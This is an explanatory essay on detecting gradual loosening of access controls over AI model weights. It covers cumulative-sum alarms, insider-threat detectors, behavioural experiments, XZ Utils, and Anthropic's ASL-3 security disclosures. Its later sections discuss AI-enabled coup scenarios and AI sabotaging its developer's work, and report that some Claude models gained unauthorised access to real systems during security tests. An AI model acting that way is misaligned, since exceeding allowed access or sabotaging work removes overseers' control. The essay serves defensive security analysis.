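
A program can compute six useful measures every week from the rules, the membership lists and the record of past changes. The last column shows the results for the invented company after its four changes.

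| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient group | Fewest people who can make a copy together | 2 for a first copy, 1 for a repeat |
| Overlap of requesters and approvers | People who can do both, out of all who can do either | 1 of 12 |
| Expansions against removals | Changes that let anybody do something new with the weights, minus changes that only take powers away | 3 |
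| Age of exceptions | Time since each exception now in force began, ignoring renewals; median and oldest | Oldest is nine months, if night cover counts as an exception |
| Independent log readers | People who receive alerts about an action, cannot take part in it, and do not work for anyone who can | 3 for a first copy, 0 for a repeat |
| Share going to the same few | Split each expansion equally among those who gain from it, then add the two largest personal totals | 83% |

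The program calculates the 83 percent by crediting Ana and Ben with half of night cover each, Ana with all of the urgent-tests change, and each of the four release operators with a quarter of the repeat rule. Ana and Ben together receive 2.5 of the three expansions. If the gains had spread evenly over the 14 people involved in copying, any two would have received about 14 percent.

These measures need careful definitions. After night cover, the overlap between requesters and approvers stayed at zero, because Ana and Ben could then approve and release copies but not request them. The overlap between approvers and release operators, however, rose from none of eight people to two of eight. A company should therefore compute the overlap for every pair of steps. A change that both widens and narrows access should count as an expansion, so that a trivial removal cannot offset it. If access that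 expires counts as a removal, temporary grants add nothing in the long run. Twenty new exceptions lasting three days each would lower the median age of exceptions even while a year-old one stayed in force, so a company should also track the age of the oldest.

### Adding up small excesses

The company could use the *cumulative sum test*, which E. S. Page published in 1954, to decide when a run of expansions is long enough to deserve a review. Bourazas (2026) describes the test in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* as a running total of how far each observation exceeds its target.

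Suppose the company normally makes one net expansion a week to the rules that protect its models. Each week, a program updates a sum that starts at zero:

```
new sum = old sum + net expansions this week - 1 - 0.5
          (or zero, if the result is negative)
```

The 1 is the normal rate and the 0.5 is the *slack*, which pulls the sum back towards zero in ordinary weeks. Without slack, chance alone would move the sum further and further from zero. Resetting a negative sum to zero keeps a quiet spring from offsetting a busy summer. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 4.

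If the rate rises to a steady two expansions a week, the sum grows by 0.5 each week and reaches the alarm level of 4 in week 8. (In Bourazas's version the sum must exceed that level, which would happen in week 9.) A limit of four expansions in any one week would never trigger an alarm, even if the company made 104 expansions in a year instead of 52.

The slack should be about half of the increase that the company most wants to catch, here from one to two. For normally distributed data, Bourazas cites a proof that no test with equally rare false alarms catches an increase of that size sooner on average than a cumulative sum with this slack. For random counts, the ideal slack in this example is 0.44, so 0.5 is close enough. A cumulative sum takes about 10 samples on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 44 for a limit on single observations, according to *Using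 ARL (Average Run Length)*, a post by the statistical software maker JMP.

The test depends on the figure for "normal". A company might be tempted to keep that figure current by using the average of the previous four weeks:

| Week | Net expansions | Sum, normal fixed at 1 | Average of previous four weeks | Sum, using that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
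| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 (alarm) | 2.00 | 0 |

The alarm disappears because two expansions a week has become normal by week 5. Using the average of the previous year as the baseline would still raise the alarm in this case, in week 10. But if the rate rose by a hundredth of an expansion each week, doubling in about two years, it would never exceed that average by more than 0.27, so the slack would always keep the sum at zero. With the baseline fixed at 1, the alarm would go off in week 78. A detector whose baseline is updated from recent data can miss a slow enough drift.

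A fixed figure goes out of date as the company grows, so somebody has to revise it. That revision can hide a trend just as a baseline reset can, so it needs the same protection.

### Why most alarms will be false

Even in a company whose rules are not loosening, some weeks have three expansions and others have none. If the weekly number varies purely at random around an average of one, the test above gives a false alarm about once every 120 weeks.

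Real changes are less random than that. A reorganisation, a product launch or a wave of hiring produces requests for weeks, and each one widens somebody's access for a good reason. Such runs can make the test raise false alarms more often. In one of Bourazas's examples, a moderate correlation between neighbouring observations cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Xiang and colleagues quote Das and colleagues, who doubted that software could find every faulty permission because permissions change "very organically" and often meet one-off needs.

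True cases are also rare, so even a good test will produce mostly false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and says people still have no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

Nobody has published how often access rules erode, so the following figures are assumptions. A company runs the test for a year on 100 separate sets of rules, each of which normally has one net expansion a week. Two sets are really eroding, and the test catches both. Another 30 each go through a reorganisation, launch or burst of hiring long enough to raise one alarm. The other 68 vary at random. The company can set the alarm level at 4 or at 8.

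| Cause of alarm | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real erosion | 2 | 2 |
| Honest growth | 30 | 30 |
| Chance | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 33 |
| Share that are real | 3% | 6% |

Doubling the alarm level removes nearly all the alarms due to chance, but at two expansions a week the company would wait 16 weeks for a warning instead of eight. Honest growth would still set off alarms, because a program that only counts changes can't distinguish it from erosion. About one alarm in 16 would still be real.

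Low accuracy is tolerable when alarms are few and quick to check. Thirty-three alarms a year is fewer than one a week, and if each took half a day to check, they would occupy one person for about three and a half weeks. The danger is that somebody who has cleared fifteen alarms in a row will clear the next one without much thought.

The alarm level should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models a company that plants decoy files and watches who opens them. Waiting for a second or third visit before acting protects employees who open one by accident, but it gives a thief more time. In the paper's calculations, waiting often reduced the total harm, but acting on the first visit could be better when a theft would do far more harm than a false accusation. The paper had no data from a real company. Still, its argument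 supports a low alarm level here, because stolen weights can't be recovered and reviewing the rules doesn't involve accusing anyone.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two signs, such as a rising number of expansions and a smaller sufficient group. Hiring ten researchers produces many expansions but does not by itself lower the number of people needed for a copy, so most honest growth would not raise an alarm. But this rule can miss a case that has only one sign. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company with three risky insiders. One is a careless employee who puts a secret key into a shared description of his code and does nothing else wrong. A detector that needs two signs would never flag him, so Flynt runs a separate check for leaked keys.

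The cumulative sum test would also have missed the changes that helped Ana. The invented company made only three expansions in a year, too few for any test of weekly rates. The other measures changed much sooner. The smallest sufficient group shrank from three to two in spring, and the company could have reviewed any such decrease without waiting for a trend. The number of independent log readers for repeat copies fell from three to zero in one step. An alarm on the trend is therefore most useful for rules that change often, such as the membership of large groups. A simple alert on any loss suits the few rules that determine who can copy the weights.

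### What published detectors achieve

Nearly all published tests of detectors examine what employees do with their access. Parisel's comes closest to testing how access itself changes. These tests still show how hard it is to keep false alarms down.

The best evidence from a working company comes from Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that Google has used since 2018. It learns which files and systems an employee is likely to open, given their job, their meetings and the people they work with, and it scores each access by how unusual it is. In a two-week test, fifteen employees posed as disloyal insiders, and some of them looked for secret AI research, including model weights. If security staff had investigated the ten most suspicious of the company's more than 100,000 people each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen.

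That is a false-alarm rate below 0.01 percent of the workforce per day, which is extremely low for the field. Finding three or four people still takes about 140 investigations in two weeks. Kantchelian and colleagues chose to miss most attackers because a higher false-alarm rate was unworkable. At 10 million events a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 false alerts daily, and analysts would soon ignore them.

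Facade worked well despite reorganisations. A version trained a year earlier performed almost as well as a new one, because the program receives updated information every day about each person's team and colleagues. A trend alarm could likewise use staff records to distinguish a transfer between teams from a real loosening of access.

But Facade would probably not detect gradual erosion. It cannot detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, and copying weights is part of Ana's job. It also discards unusual accesses that several similar colleagues make at about the same time, on the assumption that corrupting several people is harder than corrupting one. This would help a team whose access had widened together avoid detection. Kantchelian and colleagues also tested Facade after adding copies of the simulated attacks to its training data as normal behaviour. With four copies of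 each attack, it could still detect some, but with 256 it did worse than guessing.

Other researchers report much higher false-alarm rates, mostly on the CERT dataset, a collection of invented company logs. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 4.76 percent on one version of the data, compared with 12.22 percent for an earlier method, while catching about 97 percent of the threats. At 4.76 percent, a check of 1,000 innocent employees would produce about 48 false accusations. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms on the same version from about 80 a day to about six. It found 81 percent of the insiders, and 58 percent of the people it flagged were insiders. A simpler method in the same comparison raised a false alarm less than once every two days but found almost none of the insiders.

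*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* describes the CERT data as coming from a real enterprise, but Flynt describes it as synthetic, as do Kantchelian and colleagues. Simulated employees behave more predictably than real ones, so a real company would probably see more false alarms.

Language models have had very uneven results. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two of them on 381 normal logs and four that contained an insider threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised false alarms on just over 10 percent of the normal logs, and GPT-4o on 44.5 percent. About one in 43 of GPT-4o's warnings was correct. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when threats are this rare, because a program that called every log normal would have been 99 percent accurate while missing all four threats.

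Both models are now old. Flynt tested ten others, nearly all of them newer, and again found large differences. Eight of them received the same score for their final verdicts on the simulated employees, so a company comparing only those scores could not have told them apart. But in a test period when nobody had done anything wrong, the best of the eight flagged one of 48 employees and the second worst flagged three. The worst, Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the oldest of the ten, flagged 39.

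### What an alarm should lead to

An alarm should lead to a review of the whole series of changes by people who approved none of them. Somebody who approved a change has already judged it reasonable and would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. At the invented company, this rules out the head of security, the research director and the head of audit. Ana and Ben are also ruled out because they gained from the changes. The company would probably need a board member or an outside auditor, because so many of its managers approved at least one change.

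The reviewers first need to know where to start reading. Bourazas suggests estimating that a shift began just after the sum was last at zero, which is week 1 in the table above. That date shows when the pace changed, but a recent grant may be dangerous only when combined with one from years ago. The reviewers should therefore also see a cumulative diff, along with changes that gave nobody new powers, such as rerouted alerts.

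Reading the full record can make detection much easier. One of Flynt's simulated insiders copies files in bulk, compresses them and moves the archive out, each on a different day. No single stage produces enough signals to trigger an investigation. All ten language models connected the three stages when they received everything recorded about him. But the simulated records contained a field pointing from the last stage back to the first, so real logs would be harder to read.

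The company should slow down until the review is over. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes that whenever a cumulative sum raises an alarm, the operator collect data as fast as possible until the alarm clears or the process stops. A company could recompute its measures daily instead of weekly and allow further expansions of the same rules only in an emergency.

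The reviewers then decide what to do about each expansion. If they find, for example, that the company hired twelve people and every new permission belongs to one of them, they can close the case in an hour. They might also keep a change with an added protection, or reverse it. Whatever they decide, they should write down the reason, and the sum can restart from zero. They should not raise the normal rate just because the recent rate was harmless, since the next increase would then start from a higher level.

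The review should not begin as an investigation of the people who gained access. Most alarms will have an innocent explanation, and evidence against a person can be misleading. In Flynt's simulation, an attacker phones an employee, Chris, and then logs in to his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, yet eight still named Chris, the victim, as a suspect. Ana gained her powers because she worked nights and ran urgent tests. If the company treated her as a suspect, her colleagues would have a reason to arrange their access informally, in ways no program could count.

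The case for an alarm depends partly on whether people who review small changes one at a time tend to miss where the changes are leading. If they already notice, a company would gain little from an alarm.

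## Do reviewers overlook gradual change?

Most warnings about erosion assume that people accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), the best-known experiment on people who judge others' conduct, reported that they approved far more cheating when it grew gradually, but Bazerman has since withdrawn his support for that claim.

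### Pennies in a jar

In the first of the four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar, which the participant could approve or reject. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in round 11. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From round 11 to round 16, both groups saw the same photographs and estimates, so any difference between them had to come from what they saw in the first ten rounds.

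Approvers earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 if it was outside the 10 percent limit. Gino and Bazerman wanted these incentives to resemble those of an auditor who depends on the client's fees. The temptation was weak, because approving a $14 estimate outside the limit earned 56 cents and risked an average fine of 50 cents.

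Later studies changed how participants were paid. In one, some participants received a flat fee whatever they decided. In another, participants earned $1 for each correct verdict, so they had a financial incentive to reject an inflated estimate.

| Study | Participants | What approvers earned | Approvals after a gradual rise | Approvals after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
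| 2 | 74 | Share of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | Share of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 per correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In every row, people who had seen a gradual rise approved more of the inflated estimates. What people were paid for also seemed to matter a lot. After a gradual rise, they approved about half of the inflated estimates when they were paid for approving, but only a fifth when they were paid for accuracy. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies with different participants.

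The people who saw a jump also became more willing to approve the inflated estimates. In Study 1, 3 percent of them approved the first $14 estimate, and 37 percent approved the last one, five rounds later. Gino and Bazerman suggested that these participants might have got used to the inflated estimates or begun to doubt their own judgement. On this evidence, a reviewer who refuses an open request in January could approve it by June if somebody kept submitting it.

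### Did the approvers notice?

Study 2 measured what the approvers believed. After 12 rounds of approving or rejecting, they made their own estimates for the last four rounds and earned money only if they were within 10 percent of the true amount. People who had seen the gradual rise estimated the jar's value at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump.

The gradual rise had therefore shifted their sense of what the jar held, but by much less than $4. Someone who believed the average figure, $11.14, could not honestly approve an estimate of $14. Some approvers may have believed a higher figure, but many probably suspected the estimates were too high and signed anyway.

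Gino and Bazerman argued that part of the effect happened without people's awareness. In Study 3, people took 5.6 seconds over each decision after a gradual rise and 7.4 seconds after a jump. They also completed 12 word fragments such as "C H _ _ _", which could become "cheat" or "chime". Those who had seen the gradual rise averaged 0.96 words related to dishonesty, compared with 1.34 for those who had seen the jump.

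Even taken at face value, this is weak evidence about awareness. People may take longer to decide after a sudden jump simply because it surprises them. The word test suggests that people were thinking less about cheating after a gradual rise, but they might have missed the inflation or noticed it and thought it unimportant. Gino and Bazerman left open whether watchdogs fail to notice a gradual change or fail to see it as wrong.

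### What remains of the finding

In 2023 Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her co-authors then used a project called Many Co-Authors to publish what they knew about the data behind their joint work. Its entry for the jar paper lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman, the only other author, said he had never had access to the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the results. The entry does not allege that anyone falsified these data.

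In February 2025 Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one failed replication of the paper, possibly the same one, and no successful replications.

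Bazerman's statement doesn't give the number of participants in the replication or the size of any difference between the groups. Both matter, because a small replication can miss a real effect. But Bazerman co-wrote the original paper, knew the details of the replication, and still withdrew his support. An argument about access reviews should therefore give almost no weight to the numbers in the table.

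A failed replication doesn't show that people notice gradual change. Whether they do is about as uncertain as it was before 2009, when the idea that they overlook it was plausible but untested.

Even if its results had held, the experiment would have been a poor match for access reviews. Participants saw the whole jar and the whole estimate in every round, so they could have rejected the $14 estimate without remembering earlier rounds. Access reviewers usually see only the lines that changed, not how many people it now takes to copy the weights or how many it should take.

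### Auditors who learn of a small breach

In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 80 auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms to rate the risk of fraud at an invented company. The company's controller, a senior accountant, had recorded a suspiciously low estimate of future warranty repair costs. Some auditors also read that he had broken a minor company rule by giving old marketing items to employees, while others read that he had decided against it.

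The breach barely changed the auditors' average rating, which was 4.66 with the breach and 4.59 without it on a scale from 0 to 7. Their ratings rose much more, from 4.01 to 5.19, when the finance chief was unkind to staff and aggressive about profits.

These auditors had the information but did not treat it as a warning, and they may well have been right. In a companion experiment, Rose and colleagues gave controllers and business students the same two decisions in different orders. Among participants willing to break the gift rule, those who did so first misreported the warranty cost no more than those who faced the warranty decision first. Under an aggressive finance chief, those who broke the gift rule first misreported the cost less.

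The study tested one earlier breach, of an unrelated rule, so it cannot show how auditors would respond to a long series. It does suggest that a reviewer given a person's history may not know which parts matter. A list of Ana's past permissions would have the same weakness unless it showed what those permissions together let her do.

### People who take the steps themselves

Two other papers that often come up in this debate are about people who do wrong, who may behave quite differently from the people who check them. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied whether small acts of cheating lead to larger ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students in one experiment solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers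 detect cheating later.

One group of students could earn 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another could earn $2.50 in every round, and the last group could earn nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the third. The students whose pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others. Welsh and colleagues explain this by *moral disengagement*, in which people find excuses for a small wrong and then stretch the same excuses to cover a larger one.

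This finding is relevant to how people use permissions they already have. An engineer who once looks at a model for a purpose outside her request may find it easier to do more the next time, so access reviewers have a reason to respond to small misuses early. But Ana and Ben broke no rule, so they had nothing to excuse. Nobody in the experiment had to approve the students' claims either, so it doesn't show whether an approver would have noticed the claims growing.

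In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found something close to the opposite. In their game, two players ran construction companies that bid for a public contract. In the first study, 86 students each played against a computer, and a computer also played the official who awarded the contract. Some participants could bribe the official with a private holiday, which gave them an advantage in every later round. Others had to invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, before they could offer the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total.

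More people committed the serious bribe when they could do it in one step. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes three further studies that found the same pattern, including two with real money at stake. Participants consistently rated the serious bribe as less moral than the mild one, so they knew it was worse. Köbis thought people may prefer to do wrong once and get it over with, especially when the decisions follow one another quickly.

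The two results are compatible because the experiments offered different choices. In the cheating experiment, the gradual group could cheat in any round, whatever they had done before. In the bribery game, participants on the gradual route had to pay the small bribe before they could pay the large one, so anyone unwilling to bribe twice dropped out. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes this requirement as the only difference between the game's conditions.

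Gradual access has the same disadvantage for somebody who plans to misuse it. If four reviewers each approve nine small requests in ten, a plan that needs all four approvals succeeds about 66 percent of the time. It also takes a year and leaves four records. That is still better than one request that everybody would refuse, but a person with enough authority to get a single large request approved has little reason to make small ones. The official in the first bribery study was a computer program, so the study did not test whether a real official would have found one large bribe harder to accept than two smaller ones.

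### How XZ Utils gained a second maintainer

Security specialists often cite XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux, as a real case of someone gaining authority in small steps. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. The project's mailing list and code history are public, so anyone can follow what happened.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. More followed, and in 2022 Collin began adding them to the program. That spring, other accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to bring in a new maintainer. Many investigators now suspect that these accounts were part of the same scheme. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. In June he wrote that Jia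 Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the XZ Utils code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan released a new version for the first time. The same month, Google accepted a change that made Jia Tan the contact for XZ Utils faults found by its automated testing service for open-source software. In early 2024, Jia Tan used this position to add a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, to two new versions. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins on his test machine had become slow.

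Some of this resembles what happened at the invented company. Jia Tan gained the power to write changes, then to accept them, then to publish them, and finally began receiving the reports that might have revealed a problem. Each step had an ordinary reason, and somebody approved it.

But the case is poor evidence that gradual change deceives reviewers. Collin knew about nearly every step because he had agreed to it, and he described the overall result in public while it was happening. He would have learned little from a cumulative diff. He needed help, and Jia Tan had done useful work for more than a year. Collin didn't know who Jia Tan really was, and he wouldn't have known either if he had handed over everything in one day.

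The people who packaged XZ Utils for Linux, by contrast, received new versions from a new person without a summary of how control of the project had changed. A summary might have led them to ask questions, though volunteers often hand projects to newcomers, usually without harm. People remember XZ Utils because it ended badly, so it can't show how often such a sequence of changes is dangerous.

### Growing used to the total, or never seeing it

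Two different failures can produce a record of approvals. Suppose the research director approves the urgent-tests change, which lets Ana and Ben make a first copy of the weights by themselves. She may have known this and approved it because night cover had already reduced the number of people needed to two, which had come to seem normal. Or she may have known only that the change would let Ana submit requests.

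These failures need different remedies. If the director never saw the total, the company can show it to her, and a program can calculate it in seconds. If she saw it but had grown used to it, showing it to her again will not help much. The company would need a limit set before the changes began, or a reviewer who had not watched them happen.

The claim that reviewers grow used to a rising total rested mainly on the jar experiments, which no longer support it. Baumer and colleagues suspected that their students were biased towards keeping access, but any such bias could not have come from getting used to earlier lists, because the students saw only one list, once.

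The evidence that reviewers lack information is better, though still indirect. The administrator in Groll's study had not heard that two people had left, and the PolicySummarizer participants did much better with a computed diff. Neither study involved a series of changes, but a reviewer cannot object to additions she never sees.

An experiment is needed to find out whether reviewers would object if they saw the total effect of the changes. In Baumer and colleagues' study, students had all the information they needed and still kept some excessive permissions. Showing reviewers the total is probably necessary, but it may not be enough.

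### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given access reviewers a series of changes and measured whether they noticed where the changes were leading. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Reviewers would judge changes to one set of rules that eventually let two people copy the weights without involving anyone else. Half of the reviewers would judge four small changes, and the other half would judge one large change with the same result. Within each half, some would see an ordinary effective-permission diff, and the others would also see how many people are now needed to copy the weights and how many were needed at the start.

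If missing information is the main problem, reviewers who saw only the small diffs would approve far more often than everyone else, and showing the totals would remove most of the gap. The gap would remain even with the totals on the screen if habit is the main problem. Afterwards, the researchers should ask every reviewer how many people a copy now requires, to separate two groups that the jar experiments did not. Reviewers who approved the last change and answer "two" noticed the result and accepted it, while those who answer "three" missed it.

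Finding enough reviewers is harder. If 24 percent of people approve one large change and 52 percent approve the last of several small ones, as in the first jar study, about 45 reviewers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a gap half as wide would take about 170 in each group. Few companies have that many people who approve access to anything important. Students could take part instead, but they would not face the complaints that reviewers get when they refuse a colleague.

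An AI developer could still run a small version of this test on its own records. It could take the past year's changes to the rules on copying weights and show them, in order, to a dozen employees who had approved none of them. Only half would see the running totals. With so few people, the test could detect only a very large difference between the two groups, but the company would at least learn whether anyone stopped the series, and at which change.

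## Small steps or open decisions: the record at AI developers

Reviewers can block a change only if someone has to ask for their approval. An AI company's chief executive who wants sole use of its best model could simply order it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few people with exclusive access to future AI systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers could seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Company executives or government officials could gain such access by demanding it "on security or productivity grounds".

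An executive could restrict access for reasons that sound ordinary and might even be true. One is that spies are trying to steal the model, so only five people may use it for now. Another is that computing power is short and one project needs all of it.

Companies already restrict access for good reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its response. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company is reducing the number of human and software accounts that can reach the weights or customers' data. This is sensible, and nothing suggests that anyone wants the weights for themselves. But outsiders would read much the same announcement if a cut left a few people able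 to act alone, as the cut from 14 people to seven did at the invented company.

Another argument for worrying mainly about open decisions is that an executive can usually change the rules as well as use them, so a minimum of three people lasts only as long as she accepts it. Forethought's researchers concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. An order is also faster than a year of small requests, any of which a reviewer might refuse.

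In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but management argues successfully that this would harm productivity. The system will therefore obey instructions that are legal but unethical, including some that could later enable a coup. The engineers see the danger and say so but lose the argument, so a clearer record of the change would not have helped them.

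### How small steps help an order along

Suppose the chief executive of the invented company orders a private copy of the weights. Under the original rules, she needs three people to carry out the order, and the auditors will hear about it. After the four changes, she needs only Ana. If Ana complies, the chief executive never has to order a change to the rules, which other people would have noticed.

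Small steps can also make the order that creates exclusive access look unremarkable. A company might first give a few people all the access they need through exceptions and wider roles, each granted for convenience. Later, it might remove most other people from the access list for security. That final order would look like a tightening of access, and it would reduce the number of people with access, which an auditor checks.

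Forethought offers three reasons to build safeguards that a leader might later try to remove. Some safeguards, such as government oversight, are beyond one leader's power to remove. Others are harder to remove if they cause little inconvenience and people understand why they exist. And without a clear opportunity, some leaders might never think of seizing power. The last two reasons also make gradual erosion more worrying, because it can weaken a safeguard without provoking an argument and can create that opportunity.

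How much small steps matter therefore depends on how well a company restrains its leaders. If the chief executive can quickly rewrite the rules on her own, counting permissions protects the company against its staff but not against her. If only the board can loosen the main rules, she has more reason to use small changes that never reach the board. Forethought recommends information security that holds even against senior executives, and a company that achieved this would have to watch for both open decisions to loosen the rules and small steps.

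There is no well-documented public case of either small steps or an open decision giving a few people sole control of a frontier model's weights. The available evidence is mostly what companies publish about their own rules. Anthropic has published a lot, so outsiders can criticise it in more detail than they can criticise its competitors, but this doesn't mean its security is worse.

### What Anthropic disclosed in May 2025

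Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out publicly which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Early versions sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security was meant to stop most attempts to steal the model weights, including those by organised criminals. One trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

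Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive these protections. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. In the paper, Anthropic described a few of more than 100 new security controls.

The most relevant safeguard is two-party control over the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. The hypothetical researcher went through a similar process for her fourteen days. Anthropic also began limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would be detected long before copying a whole model.

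Other controls apply to changes in the rules and software. For code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic began requiring extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team to own each critical part. To keep engineers productive, it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially those to less sensitive files. Claude also sped up re-review of minor updates to changes that people had already approved.

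Re-reviews are a likely place for a small loosening of access controls to go unnoticed. An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake in an approved change needs approval again, which reviewers find tedious. Most such updates are minor, but the edit that made forty people eligible to run code on the weights was also short. Claude might notice such an edit more reliably than a tired colleague, but if it were asked only whether the latest update was minor, it would miss the same things as anyone reading an ordinary diff. A company could avoid this by having the AI reviewer recompute the smallest sufficient group after every update.

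Anthropic described Claude as adding to its reviews, not as approving changes alone. If a company let an AI system be the second approver, it should not count the system as a person in the smallest sufficient group, because anyone who can retrain or reinstruct the system could obtain its approval. That would be a modest version of the loyal AI workforce that Forethought warns about.

Anthropic also said it planned to resolve and reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses around them, and to make the figures on how promptly it resolved exceptions easier to see. The company evidently had some exceptions, as one would expect so soon after introducing so many controls. It did not disclose how many there were, how old they were, or whether any affected the weights.

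Other exemptions apply to customers. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers about biological weapons, and it can exempt vetted organisations with a legitimate scientific need from some of this blocking. It monitors their use and can switch the blocking back on. The risk is lower because these customers never hold the model's weights, but the list of exempted organisations can still grow through a series of individually reasonable approvals.

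These disclosures suggest that Anthropic took the problem seriously, and outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls. But the disclosures are not enough to calculate a smallest sufficient group. Two-party control implies that access takes at least two people, but Ana and Ben would satisfy that rule. An outsider would also need to know how many employees can request access, who can approve a request, and whether two close colleagues can approve each other's requests.

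### The footnote in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Its only substantive change, to a footnote about employees who might steal the weights, altered what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve.

Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people whom ASL-3 security had to stop. These are skilled employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, and also all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a government was involved. Anthropic defined the two kinds of insider by their access:

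- A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access.

ASL-3 security now had to protect only against basic insiders. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition doesn't depend on skill. A new engineer who is eligible to request access counts as a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the accounts department counts as a basic one.

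Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its public list of versions. The policy's changelog gives a reason for each kind of danger that ASL-3 security was meant to address. For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, so the relatively few employees able to steal a model would not add much risk. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. For AI that can do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic thought the main danger was that the AI would sabotage the company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

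Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected publicly the day after the ASL-3 announcement. He doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or disclosed how many employees could get access to one. He guessed that the phrase might cover a high fraction of the technical staff if it includes everyone who can work with the weights other than through a restricted interface.

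He also disputed the reasons. Somebody might steal a model for its value, and the model might then spread to many people, including those who want weapons. A stolen model that speeds up AI research would help less careful developers. And criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't defend against its own employees may not be able to defend against criminals either.

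The last objection is only partly convincing, because the standard still covered criminal groups and two-party control is meant to make one stolen account less useful. Greenblatt's point about a stolen model spreading is stronger. Anthropic compared a few employees with many outside users, but a single employee who published the weights would give all of those users a model without safeguards.

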